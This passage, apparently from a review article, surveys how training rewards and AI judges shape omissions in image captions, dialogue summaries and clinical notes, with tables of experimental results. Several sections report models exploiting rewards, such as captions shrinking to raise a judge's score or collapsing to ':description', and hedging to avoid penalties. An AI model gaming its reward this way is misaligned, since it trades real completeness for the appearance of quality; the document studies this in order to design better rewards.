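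Sarker and colleagues leave models with more than 8 billion parameters to future work. Lee's comparison would be hard to run on the largest closed models because it requires the model from before preference optimisation and its scores for each token. Training against hallucinations could help explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 named fewer than half of the missing objects in Jiang and colleagues' test, but so could captions that rarely mention absences. The problem may also extend beyond object-based targets, since captions became shorter in *ClaimDiff-RL* when an AI judge scored them as a whole.

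## Long captions scored by an AI judge

Unlike a reward based on COCO's object labels, an AI judge that sees the photograph can credit a caption for mentioning that a kettle has no lid, because nobody has to list in advance what a caption may contain. Developers therefore use such judges to train models that write long captions, but they must still turn the judge's findings into a single number. *ClaimDiff-RL*, from May 2026, compares two ways of doing this. In one, the judge gives the caption an overall score. In the other, it lists the differences between the caption and a reference, checks them against the image and counts the errors.

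### The experiment

The team started with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open vision-language model with 32 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate captions that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, had written for two million images. They then used reinforcement learning on 10,000 images from the same pool. The model wrote eight captions for each image, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored them as the judge, and training made the captions that scored above the group's average more likely.

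The overall score was a whole number from 0 to 10. In one version, the judge received only the image and the caption. In the other, it also received a reference caption written by Gemini and a warning that the reference might be incomplete or wrong. The difference reward always used the reference. Every version used the same starting model, images and training settings, so only the reward differed.

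To measure the results, the team collected 160 images with captions written by people. Gemini compared each model's captions with the human ones, checked the differences against the image, and counted hallucinations and missing facts. A true detail that the human caption lacked did not count as a hallucination.

### Shorter captions with fewer facts

Training on either overall score quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions became much shorter and missed more facts. The effect was stronger when the judge had no reference. The reward rose quickly throughout training.

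The table shows F1 scores on Capability, the benchmark from *What Is a Good Caption?*. The average covers nine kinds of content, four of which appear here.

| Training | Average | Objects | Counts | Spatial relations | Camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 81.2 | 44.1 | 57.9 | 63.8 |
| Overall score, with reference | 67.9 | 79.8 | 37.0 | 57.2 | 66.3 |
| Overall score, no reference | 65.8 | 74.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 | 67.3 |
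| Difference reward, relative | 71.5 | 82.8 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 67.0 |
| Difference reward, model's errors only | 69.3 | 79.5 | 45.6 | 59.0 | 65.5 |

Counts worsened most under the overall scores and improved under the relative difference reward. Camera angle improved under every reward, so training on the overall scores did not remove all kinds of content equally.

This case meets the three-part test for blaming the target better than the earlier cases do. The content was in the images, the model described more of it before reinforcement learning, and changing only the reward changed what the model left out.

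It is less clear which feature of the overall score made the captions shrink. Under both sets of instructions, the judge had to consider coverage but penalise hallucination more than omission. The captions may have shrunk because of that weighting rather than because the judge gave a single number. However, the difference reward also treated false claims as worse than omissions, and captions under that reward stayed much longer.

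Other judges can push captions in the opposite direction. In *CapRL*, Xing and colleagues used two smaller models as judges to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B. With a judge called UnifiedReward, the captions shrank until the model wrote only ":description". They attribute this to the judge's training data, which included many short captions from image-generation datasets. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself was the judge, the trained model wrote long passages that had nothing to do with the image. *CCCaption* (2026) also lists excessive length and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has caused in captioning. Training on an overall score thus passes the judge's preferences on to the model, and a developer can't tell from the score whether a caption became more accurate or just said less.

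### How the difference reward works

The difference reward makes the judge look for omissions explicitly:

1. The judge compares the model's caption with the reference and lists the differences.
2. It checks each difference against the image and decides whether one caption, both or neither is right.
3. It names the error in each caption, if there is one, and rates its severity. A false claim is major, a missing or incomplete detail is medium, and a fault of style is minor.
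4. A major error counts 1.6, a medium one 1.25 and a minor one 1. Adding these up gives an error total for the model's caption and another for the reference.

The relative version of the reward is then:

reward = ½ − ½ × (model's errors − reference's errors) / (1.6 × number of differences)

The fraction is between −1 and 1, so the reward is between 0 and 1. It is above one half if the model's caption has fewer or milder errors than the reference.

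Suppose the photograph shows three mugs to the left of a kettle with no lid. The reference is "three mugs to the right of a kettle with no lid", which gets the side wrong, and the model writes "mugs to the left of a kettle". The reward drops by 1.25 because the model omits the number of mugs, by another 1.25 because it omits that the kettle has no lid, and by 1.6 because it correctly writes "left" where the reference has "right". The table shows how the reward changes if the model also gives a number.

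| Model's caption | Model's errors | Reference's errors | Differences | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mugs to the left of a kettle" | 2.50 | 1.60 | 3 | 0.41 |
| "Three mugs to the left of a kettle" | 1.25 | 1.60 | 2 | 0.55 |
| "Two mugs to the left of a kettle" | 2.85 | 1.60 | 3 | 0.37 |

The right number raises the reward much more than a wrong one lowers it, so giving a number increases the expected reward if the model is more than about 20% confident in it. If the reward deducted three points for a wrong claim and nothing for an omission, the model would need to be 75% confident.

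The threshold depends on the reference, though. If the reference also leaves out the number, the judge doesn't penalize the model for omitting it. A correct count can still raise the reward, because the judge can then mark the reference as incomplete, but the model now needs to be about 62% confident in its count. If neither caption mentions the lid, there is no difference to judge, so the omission doesn't lower the reward. The model doesn't have the reference when it writes, so it will learn to take more risks with the kinds of detail that references usually include.

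A second version of the reward ignores the reference's errors:

reward = 1 − model's errors / (1.6 × number of differences)

This version made the model more cautious. Hallucinations fell steadily and missing facts did not rise much, but the Capability average stayed near its starting level.

Two safeguards stop the model from earning a high reward by saying nothing definite. The first is a fixed neutral reward, which both versions give when the judge finds no differences. Without it, the second formula would have no errors to deduct, and a short or vague caption could earn full marks.

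The other safeguard discourages hedging. A model could write "two or three mugs" to avoid being wrong, so the judge's instructions treat this as an error if the image is clear. A program also counts phrases such as "possibly" and "might be", allows one for every 90 words, and multiplies the reward by exp(−0.1 × the number of extra ones). A 180-word caption with five hedges has three extra, so it keeps 74% of its reward. The model hedged 0.89 times per 100 words with this penalty and 1.75 times without it. The list of phrases also includes "around", which captions often use for positions, so the program may penalize some plain descriptions.

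Even with these safeguards, performance got worse after training step 200, so the team used the models from that step for every reward.

### Exchanging hallucinations for missing facts

The difference reward penalizes false claims and omissions separately, so developers can change how heavily each one counts. The team trained the relative version with three sets of weights and no hedging penalty, then counted the errors per caption on the 160 images.

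| Weights (minor, medium, major) | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Equal weights penalize a wrong number of mugs no more than a missing number, so the model loses nothing by guessing. This setting produced the most hallucinations and the fewest missing facts. Between the first row and the last, hallucinations fell by 0.86 per caption and missing facts rose by 0.43, or one extra missing fact for every two hallucinations avoided. Someone who has to rely on every word might accept that exchange, but the person buying the kettle might not if the caption fails to mention the lid.

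The weights alone don't easily explain the difference between the last two rows. The penalty for an omission is 78% of the penalty for a false claim in the second row and 75% in the third, yet missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.92. Some of that rise may be due to chance. The team chose the middle setting as the default. On a separate set of 3,000 images, that setting produced 0.52 more errors per caption than Gemini, compared with 0.92 and 0.86 more for the other two settings.

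### What the judge overlooks

All these counts depend on Gemini, which wrote the captions that the model first imitated, wrote the references, served as the judge during training and scored the results. To check Gemini's counts, the team had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, count the errors in the same 480 captions. The rank correlation between the two judges' counts, which would be 1 if they put the captions in the same order, was 0.537 for hallucinations but only 0.334 for missing facts. The counts also agreed less for captions from the models trained with the difference reward than for captions from before reinforcement learning. The team attributes this to the remaining errors being subtler.

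Three human experts also reviewed about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% of them correct. But they checked only the errors that Gemini had reported, so the review could not show how many errors Gemini had missed. This matters especially for omissions, because AI judges are generally worse at detecting what is absent.

Without a human caption to compare with, the judge reported 0.44 missing facts per caption instead of 0.80 for the same model, and 0.97 hallucinations instead of 1.52. The figures for missing facts are not fully comparable, because the judge was told to ignore minor background details when it had no reference. But if a judge overlooks many omissions during training, a model can raise its score by writing shorter captions. This would explain why captions shrank most when the judge gave an overall score without a reference.

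Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VCap*, found a similar pattern with a different model and judge. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a judge that is normally given both the image and a reference. When the judge was given only the image, training lowered recall on a benchmark of detailed captions from 55.6% to 53.2% and raised precision from 82.7% to 85.8%.

### Checking the reference against the image

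In VCap, the judge looks for facts that are in the reference but missing from the model's caption, and counts an omission only if the image confirms the missing fact. It also looks for claims in the caption that contradict the reference, and counts them only if the image shows that the caption is wrong. It then scores the caption separately for correctness, completeness and writing quality.

Checking the image prevents mistakes in the reference from misleading the model. Lu and colleagues argue that gaps in the reference do little harm either. Suppose an image contains N facts, the reference mentions m of them at random, and the model's caption contains c of the N. The probability that the caption covers the entire reference is:

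c/N × (c − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (c − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

Suppose an image contains ten facts and the reference caption mentions three of them. A caption with five facts has an 8% chance of including all three, a caption with six has a 17% chance, and a caption with all ten is certain to include them. The model can't predict which facts the reference will contain, so it does best to include everything, even if the reference is short.

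This argument assumes that references omit facts at random, but reporting bias makes some facts much more likely to appear than others. If references almost never mention a missing lid, the model can leave it out with almost no penalty. Lu and colleagues had the trained model write new references, then repeated the training with them. This raised recall from 58.8% to 60.9%, but references written by the model are unlikely to contain types of detail that it never mentions.

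The completeness score clearly improved coverage. When Lu and colleagues removed it from the reward, recall was 55.3%, compared with 58.8% with the full reward and 55.6% before training. Precision was almost the same as with the full reward, so training without the completeness score still made the model more accurate than before, but it didn't make the captions more complete.

In a human evaluation on 500 images, VCap's captions had the fewest confirmed omissions, at 4,137, compared with 4,289 for Seed 2.0 Pro, a ByteDance model, and 7,997 for GPT-5.4. However, VCap's captions averaged 1,511 words, which is too long for many purposes. Seed 2.0 Pro's averaged 497 and GPT-5.4's averaged 372. The method also favoured VCap, because evaluators found omissions by comparing each model's caption with those of the other four models, so every model except VCap was checked against VCap's very long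 captions.

*SC-Captioner* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also splits captions into parts, but into fixed categories. Its model writes a caption and then corrects it, and the reward depends on what the correction added and removed. According to *ClaimDiff-RL*, a parser turns the captions into sets of objects, attributes and relations, and such categories may not cover style, lighting, layout or text in the image. A model could leave out whatever the parser misses without losing reward.

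### Separate scores can still shorten captions

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with separate rewards for correctness (the share of the caption's claims that were right), coverage (the share of a reference's claims that the caption covered) and language quality. The captions still became 38% shorter. They did worse than the original captions on a measure of correctness and completeness, although slightly more of *CaptionQA*'s questions could be answered from them.

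An upper limit on length did not help. Captions became 55% longer than before training under a rule that set the language reward to zero if a caption was less than half or more than twice as long as the reference. With this rule in place, removing the coverage reward lowered the *CaptionQA* score only from 75.0 to 74.9. In this experiment, a minimum length did more to prevent short captions than the coverage reward did.

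The method of combining the rewards also mattered. If developers just add them up, a caption that gains as much in correctness as it loses in coverage gets the same total as before. Training on this sum made captions 27% shorter and lowered the *CaptionQA* score from 70.0 to 67.0. The team avoided this by putting the rewards on a common scale before adding them, so that coverage influenced training as much as correctness did.

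### Questions that the caption must answer

*CapRL* rewards captions for the questions they help a text-only model answer, instead of asking a judge to rate the captions. A larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes the questions. One question per image was enough to raise the average score on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and three raised it to 48.5.

A single question probably works so well because the model writes the caption without knowing what the question will be. It has to include anything the question might be about, just as VCap's model has to allow for anything that might be in the reference. As with VCap, the model can leave out whatever isn't checked without penalty. That includes missing lids, if no question is about them, and details that were too hard for the small model that filtered the questions.

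The reward also doesn't penalize length, and it penalizes a false statement only if the statement leads to a wrong answer. When Ye and colleagues tested *CapRL*'s 3-billion-parameter model, its captions were about three times as long as those of the model it started from. The longer captions scored 82.6 on *CaptionQA*, up from 70.0, but did worse on CapArena, which compares captions in pairs for overall quality. Longer captions can therefore preserve more content for a question-answering program and still be worse for people to read.

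### Rewards that depend on position

A long caption can also become less informative towards its end. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the captions of six models into quarters and compared each sentence with claims from a detailed human reference. On average, 10% of sentences in the first quarter and 28% in the last neither matched nor contradicted any claim. Some of these sentences may give true details that the reference lacks. Others are vague remarks such as "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant", which can hardly be wrong but tell the reader almost nothing. Contradictions were most common in the middle, where models add finer details.

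Their training method, PAGER, therefore combines four rewards:

- Each reference claim that the caption supports earns credit, and each one that it contradicts loses some.
- Correct attributes and interactions earn a bonus if they appear in the middle half.
- Vague sentences in the last quarter lower the reward.
- So does any text beyond a length limit, which is higher for images with more reference claims.

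In the last quarter of captions by Qwen3-VL-4B, this training raised the share of sentences that matched the reference from 29.0% to 43.6% and lowered the share that contradicted it from 29.8% to 23.5%. Hu and colleagues also tried replacing the separate rewards for the middle and the end with a single weight that increased towards the end. This pushed for more detail at the end and made vague sentences slightly rarer, but 29.1% of the sentences in the last quarter contradicted the reference, nearly the same share as before training.

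PAGER deducts nothing when a caption leaves out a reference claim, because Hu and colleagues did not want to force the model to guess. An omission can still put a caption at a disadvantage, since training compares it with other captions of the same image, which may earn credit for the claim. But the model still does best to leave out claims it is too unsure about. If the credit for a right claim equals the deduction for a wrong one, and no bonus applies, those are the claims it is less than 50% sure of.

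True details that the reference lacks earn no credit, and they count toward the length limit. For example, if the human writer didn't mention that the kettle had no lid, the scoring gives the model no incentive to mention it.

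## Dialogue summaries learned from reference summaries

A summary has to leave out most of a conversation, so it is hard to say which missing content counts as an omission. Researchers have often decided by comparing a system's summary with one that a person wrote. Zou, Song and colleagues (2022) used such comparisons in *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* to build OLDS, a dataset that marks what systems' summaries left out of chats, emails, meetings and customer service conversations. The machine-written summaries came from six models, all much smaller than today's language models, that had been trained on human-written summaries like those used in the comparisons.

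### How OLDS labels an omission

In one chat, Adam and Karen discuss May, who feels depressed and refuses to see a specialist. According to the human reference, they are worried that May has depression, and Karen will ask a psychologist friend for advice. BART, one of the six models, wrote that May is depressed and doesn't want to see the specialist Karen suggested, and that Karen will call her friend for advice.

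A program finds the omissions as follows:

1. For each of the two summaries, it selects the messages in the chat that together overlap most with the summary's wording, as measured by ROUGE.
2. If a message matches only the reference, the program labels it as omitted.
3. If a message matches both summaries, the program compares the shared words. Karen's message about her friend shares "friend" with both summaries but "psychologist" only with the reference, so it also counts as omitted.
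4. If several messages lack the same words, the program keeps only the first.

In this chat, the program labels Karen's message about the psychologist and an earlier one in which Adam admits that he is worried.

Three people checked the labels for 1,000 summaries and accepted 95.4% of them on average. They saw the program's labels while judging, which may have made them more likely to agree. Word matching can also produce wrong labels. In another chat, the reference describes Yuri as devastated by the death of her rabbit. The program finds "devastated" in a message from Niamh about a rabbit she once had and labels that message as omitted.

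At least 70% of the summaries had an omission, even when the model had learned from large amounts of other text before training on the references. For meetings and customer service conversations, the figure was almost 90%. A single missing word counts as an omission, so these percentages don't measure how serious the omissions were.

### What the reference hides

Adam also asks Karen not to mention May's name when she calls for advice, and Karen promises not to. Both summaries leave this out. Someone who relied on either summary to help Karen could easily break the promise. OLDS can't label this as an omission because the reference omits it too. The human annotators couldn't catch it either, because they looked for omissions by comparing the model's summary with the reference.

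The choice of reference summary therefore changes what counts as an omission. The email dataset has a short and a long human summary of each exchange. Zou and colleagues used the short one, so leaving out something that appears only in the long one doesn't count as an omission. For customer service conversations, they used the longest of three human summaries, so more of what a model leaves out can count.

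Newer research still uses this definition. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Ryu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts an entity such as a date or a number as omitted if it is in the reference but not in the model's summary. Experts wrote the reference summaries to preserve the key information in news articles, so they should leave out less of it, but the method can't detect any key information that a reference lacks.

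### Which omissions the training target can explain

The references can explain the omissions that OLDS doesn't count, such as the request for discretion, because the model can inherit them by imitation.

The omissions that OLDS counts need a different explanation, because the reference included the missing content. Some are ordinary learning errors. All six models trained on the same references, but the one that hadn't been pretrained on other text omitted content more often than the rest, so this difference must come from the models' abilities.

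Some omissions may arise because a model outputs the most likely summary. If most people would write just "a friend" and only some would add "who is a psychologist", the model leaves out the profession, and OLDS counts this as an omission whenever the reference includes it. In such cases the training target is partly responsible. It is unclear how many omissions arise this way, because the experiment never changed the references.

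A further experiment suggests that the models often left content out because they failed to select it rather than because they couldn't express it. Zou and colleagues trained models to revise a summary when given the chat with the omitted messages separated from the rest. The revised summaries matched the references much better than revisions made without this help. On at least two of the datasets, summaries revised this way by T5-small, one of the smaller models, outscored unrevised summaries by the largest version of BART. But the omitted messages were identified from the references, so separating them gave away part of the answer, and the gain is an upper bound.

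Without a reference summary, the omitted messages were hard to find. The best detectors had F1 scores between 41% and 51%, depending on the dataset. They also did worse on better summaries. On everyday chats, one detector had an F1 score of 56% for the weakest model's summaries and 38% for BART's.

### Completeness in summaries by language models

Today's language models learn from many kinds of text and feedback, so their omissions are harder to trace to one set of references. Developers can still measure completeness by listing the key facts in a document and checking how many a summary covers. *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) did this for summaries by nine systems, including older summarisers and large language models. As judged by GPT-4o, the summaries covered an average of 46.4% of the key facts. All nine systems date from 2024 or earlier, so this figure is weak evidence about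 the newest models.

Yun and colleagues then had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, revise the summaries using feedback from an AI judge. The table shows how the scores changed with the kind of feedback. Faithfulness means avoiding factual errors, and conciseness means avoiding unnecessary detail.

| Feedback | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original summaries) | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 |
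| On faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| On conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| On completeness only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
| On all three, with ReFeed | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 |

Feedback on faithfulness alone barely changed completeness in this test, but two existing methods that correct only factual errors lowered it to 42.8 and 43.8. Yun and colleagues point out that a model may delete a whole sentence to fix a minor error, losing key information. Adding missing facts in response to feedback on completeness alone improved all three scores.

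ReFeed is a version of the same small model, trained to weigh the three kinds of feedback against each other. Its training examples came from a larger model, and the team kept only those in which the revised summary improved on all three measures. This excluded examples that fixed an error by losing a key fact. However, the feedback identified the missing facts for the model, as the labels did in the OLDS experiment. The feedback and the final scores also came from the same evaluation method, run with different models, so both could miss an important fact that was not on the list.

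### Dropped qualifications

BART's summary also stated a worry as fact. Karen thinks May may be depressed, and the reference describes Karen and Adam as worried, but BART generated "May is depressed". Omitting a qualification can thus make a summary's claim stronger than its source's.

The same can happen with scientific findings. If a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in men under 50, shortening this to "the drug lowers blood pressure" omits only a few words but makes the claim much broader. Training targets may encourage this, because leaving out a few words hardly changes a word-overlap score, and someone rating the whole summary may prefer the simpler statement. This link to training is only a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to train the same model with and without credit for keeping qualifications.

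### Changing a fact in the source

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose a way to detect missing facts, including qualifications, without a reference summary. Suppose a speaker in a meeting mentions that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. One summary repeats the figure, while another has only "a large share". The method tests each summary as follows:

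1. Someone chooses the fact to check.
2. The method replaces that fact in the source, for example with "two thirds", and leaves the rest of the source and the summary as they are.
3. A language model computes how probable it finds each word of the summary given the original source, and again given the altered one.
4. The score is the fall in the average log-probability. If the summary contains the fact, the fall should be large. If the summary omits it, the fall should be small.

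The method can also average the result over up to three replacements. Averaged over "two thirds", "one half" and "one third", the fall was 0.081 larger for the summary that included the figure than for the vague summary.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, each made up of a human reference and a copy edited to leave out one fact. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a summary with an omission as more suspect than one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The ranges cover four language models.

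| Change to the source | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Replace the fact once | 0.713–0.779 |
| Replace it in up to three ways and average | 0.764–0.825 |
| Delete the fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Use a replacement meant for another example | 0.533–0.553 |
| Delete an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| Replace the fact once, then subtract the effect of paraphrasing | 0.591–0.624 |

Unrelated changes had almost no effect, so the method responds to the chosen fact. The best method that compares only the texts reached 0.640. With a single replacement, the first method worked better for quantities (0.888) than for qualifications (0.766) or the reasons for decisions (0.719), although each group had only 20 to 24 pairs.

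The last row shows that much of the signal depends on wording. A summary often copies words from its source. Replacing "nearly three quarters" in the source with "two thirds" makes the summary's words less probable both because the fact has changed and because the source no longer contains the copied words. Replacing the phrase with "almost 75%" would remove the copied words without changing the fact. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the average effect of such paraphrases, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. Some of this fall may be noise from the subtraction, and the adjusted figures leave out four pairs without a usable paraphrase. But a summary that expresses a fact in different words from the source could still look as if it had omitted the fact.

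This method could check whether a summary of Adam and Karen's chat includes the request not to name May, but someone would first have to realise that this fact matters. The test pairs were artificial, so we don't yet know how well the method finds omissions that a model makes on its own. Twelve of the 80 pairs were constructed with defects, though excluding them changed the results very little.

### Rewarding summaries for what they let a reader reconstruct

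A reward can avoid the gaps in human references by using the source itself as the target. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters to summarise the histories of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks such as searching the web or editing code. These histories soon become too long to process cheaply. Training works as follows:

1. The model summarises the older part of a history.
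2. A program divides that part into blocks of roughly 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and hides half of them.
3. A second model, which does not change during training, tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and everything still visible.
4. An AI judge compares each reconstruction with the hidden block and scores its recall and precision.

The reward is then:

reward = average of (recall + precision) − λ × summary length / maximum length

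Without the last term, the model could raise its reward by copying most of the history. λ sets the penalty for each extra token. Suppose there are ten hidden blocks, the maximum length is 1,000 tokens and λ is 0.1, the value used for the final model. Adding a 20-token sentence then incurs a penalty of 0.002. If the sentence raises the recall of one block by 5 percentage points, it adds 0.005 to the average, so the reward goes up. If it raises recall by only 1 point, it adds 0.001 and the reward goes down. With λ at 0.5, the penalty would be 0.01, which is more than either sentence adds.

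The formula has no term for importance, so five words about a promise can score as low as five words of small talk, unless they help the second model reconstruct something else. Training also differs from use, because the second model has half of the old history during training but none of it in use. During training, the summary may therefore not need to repeat a fact that appears more than once in that history.

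The table compares training on this reward with training on an AI judge's overall score for the summary. Both versions started from the same model and used the same data and length penalty. The last three columns show accuracy on LongMemEval-S, a test of memory for past conversations.

| Summariser | Web search | Coding | All memory questions | Questions across several conversations | Questions about updated facts |
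|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full history) | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Before training | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Judge's overall score | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Reconstruction reward | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

With the reconstruction reward, agents did nearly as well as with the full history, at about a quarter of the cost. But the summaries lost a lot of detail. Accuracy on memory questions fell from 0.77 to 0.47 overall, and from 0.80 to 0.36 on questions about time. Doubling λ, the weight on the length penalty, from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered overall accuracy further, to 0.38. Reducing λ to 0.01 did no better than 0.1, so weakening the penalty did not recover the lost detail.

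The comparison also meets the three-part test for blaming the target. The answers were in the history, and before training, the model's summaries supported correct answers to 51% of the questions that drew on several conversations. Training on the judge's overall score cut this to 14%, while training on reconstruction cut it only to 41%. Training on the overall score was better for facts that had changed, so neither reward preserved more of every kind of information. However, Zhang and colleagues trained on search and coding histories, and a reward that used conversations might produce a different pattern.

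### Rewarding useful content without inviting inventions

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) point out in *MaxIM* that a reward for reconstructing the source may not fall when a false sentence is added to a good summary, because the sentence need not make the source any harder to reconstruct. In SumOne, the precision score penalizes such a sentence only if it leads the second model to write something false in a hidden block.

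MaxIM trains a model to update a summary of limited length as it reads. It combines three rewards:

- *Usefulness for later questions.* A second model, called the critic, computes how much more probable the right answers become when it sees the summary.
- *Support in the source.* The critic computes how much more probable the words of the summary become when it sees the previous summary and the new passage. An invented claim is no more probable with the source than without it, so it earns nothing or lowers the reward.
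- *Success at the task.* For scientific papers, this depends on how well another model answers questions from the final summary. For conversations, it is an AI judge's rating of how accurately the final summary describes the user.

Rewarding only usefulness could encourage a model to make things up, because a summary might include a plausible claim that points to the right answer but that the source doesn't support.

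In one test, the model read scientific papers 500 tokens at a time and kept a summary of at most 500 tokens. Another model then answered multiple-choice questions from the summary alone. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost a third of a point, and "insufficient information" scored zero. The table gives the scores as percentages. It also includes scores from a separate test on technical details from early in each paper, such as the reasons for a design choice.

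| Training | Main test | Early details | Supported claims per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 17.4 | 33.0 |
| Imitation of summaries by a newer model | 38.8 | 12.5 | 21.0 |
| Task reward only | 54.4 | 32.2 | 47.3 |
| Usefulness and support only | 50.3 | not tested | 63.4 |
| All three rewards | 66.4 | 48.6 | 54.0 |

Imitation improved the main score but made the model lose more early details than it did before training. Jeong and colleagues attribute the weak results of imitation to errors that build up over as many as 25 updates. The version without the task reward kept the most supported claims but answered fewer questions than the full version, so a summary can keep more content and still leave out what a reader needs. Limited room also explains part of the untrained model's low score, which rose to 64.3% with 2,000 tokens instead of 500.

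Removing the reward for support lowered the main score from 66.4% to 51.5%. Only about 1% of claims contradicted the papers with or without that reward, so more invented claims can't explain the drop. The reward mattered more for accuracy in summaries of conversations between users and an assistant, which had to record the user's goals, preferences and constraints. With all three rewards, 4.3% of claims in these summaries contradicted the conversation, compared with 6.5% without the reward for support and 11.0% before training.

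A poor summary of a conversation can be worse than none. In a simulation, the assistant saw only the latest exchange, with or without a summary. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated user satisfaction on a ten-point scale. Compared with no summary, summaries from the model trained on the task reward alone lowered the rating by 0.30 points. Summaries from the model trained on all three rewards raised it by 0.05 points, which could be chance.

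For the scientific papers, MaxIM has the same limit as the question-based rewards for captions. If none of the five questions about a paper depends on whether a result holds only for men under 50, training does little to encourage the model to include that qualification in its 500 tokens.

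## Clinical notes and the judges that check them

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft notes for clinicians to sign. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of such notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of hospital records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

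Fox and colleagues also audited three commercial scribes. A verification panel confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of 565 notes, most often missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. It confirmed an omission in 87 notes (15%). That is probably an undercount, because the panel confirmed only 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 32.2% of suspected wrong doses.

Developers who want more complete notes could train a model on notes that clinicians wrote, or have an AI judge check each note for missing content. Fox and colleagues found serious problems with both approaches. They work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and they designed one of the remedies they propose.

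### What clinicians' notes leave out

Researchers often score machine-written notes against clinicians' notes of the same consultation. Two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, supply these reference notes. PriMock57 contains consultations between UK clinicians and actors, and ACI-Bench contains simulated visits to US clinics. Fox and colleagues had an AI model compare 98 of the reference notes with their transcripts. In every note, the model found at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understands or treats the patient.

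| | PriMock57 | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 53 | 45 |
| All discrepancies | 1,030 | 703 |
| Missing facts | 574 (56%) | 356 (51%) |
| Errors | 195 | 98 |
| Statements without support | 154 | 193 |
| Uncertainty turned into fact | 107 | 56 |
| Material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |

In one consultation, the clinician says "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note records a definite diagnosis.

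The finding that all 98 notes were flawed depends on a single AI auditor with a strict standard. PriMock57's notes are also short by design, and a good note can leave out much of what a patient says. In a separate check, the same kind of fact extraction recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had listed for other consultations. So the auditor probably read the transcripts well, but some of the missing facts may not have belonged in the notes.

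A model trained to imitate these notes would probably learn some of their omissions. The PriMock57 notes lacked an average of 5.8 material facts each, and the ACI-Bench notes lacked 4.1. As with captions, the model would mainly learn habits that many clinicians share, such as any tendency to skip symptoms a patient denied having, rather than one clinician's failure to record an allergy. This is a prediction, because Fox and colleagues didn't train a model on the notes.

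Scoring against clinicians' notes can also penalise a more complete note, as with captions. Suppose a transcript contains 25 important facts and the clinician's note has 19 of them. Under a strict comparison with that note, a machine-written note with the same 19 facts gets an F1 score of 100%, while one with all 25 gets 86%.

An AI judge could check the extra facts against the transcript, but the reference may still mislead it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a judge look for errors in news summaries. The judge was more precise when it saw the source article, but also giving it a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Kumar and colleagues also work at a company, Hosho, and studied errors in general rather than omissions.

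### Building notes with a known omission

To test whether a judge can find omissions, researchers need notes that certainly lack a particular fact. Fox and colleagues made them as follows:

1. A model lists the facts in a transcript without seeing any note. Three AI reviewers check the list for unsupported facts, trivial or missing ones, and information from outside the transcript.
2. A model corrects the clinician's note using the list. This gives the clean note.
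3. Two models from different families find every place where the clean note states a chosen fact.
4. A program deletes the fact from all these places, or only from the main one.
5. Two models check that the deleted statement is gone, that no other fact went with it and that the note still reads naturally. Fox and colleagues discard any note that fails.

Only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed the last step. A trace of the fact often survived because 32% of the facts in the clinical notes appeared in more than one place. Other attempts failed because the cut was noticeable or the target combined several facts.

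The benchmark contains 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. The copy lacks a fact in 298 pairs and contains an added or altered statement in 202. Models also graded how much each missing fact mattered. Without written criteria, two models hardly agreed, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With criteria, kappa was 0.66, although a different pair of models did the grading. Under these criteria, a fact is critical if omitting it could change the patient's care or create a safety risk, as with a drug allergy.

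### What the judges detected

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model, on 495 of the pairs. Each judge read the transcript and one note. The designs differed in what the judge had to check, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times.

The first two columns of results show how often the judge rated the flawed note below its clean counterpart, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns show how often the judge flagged a single note.

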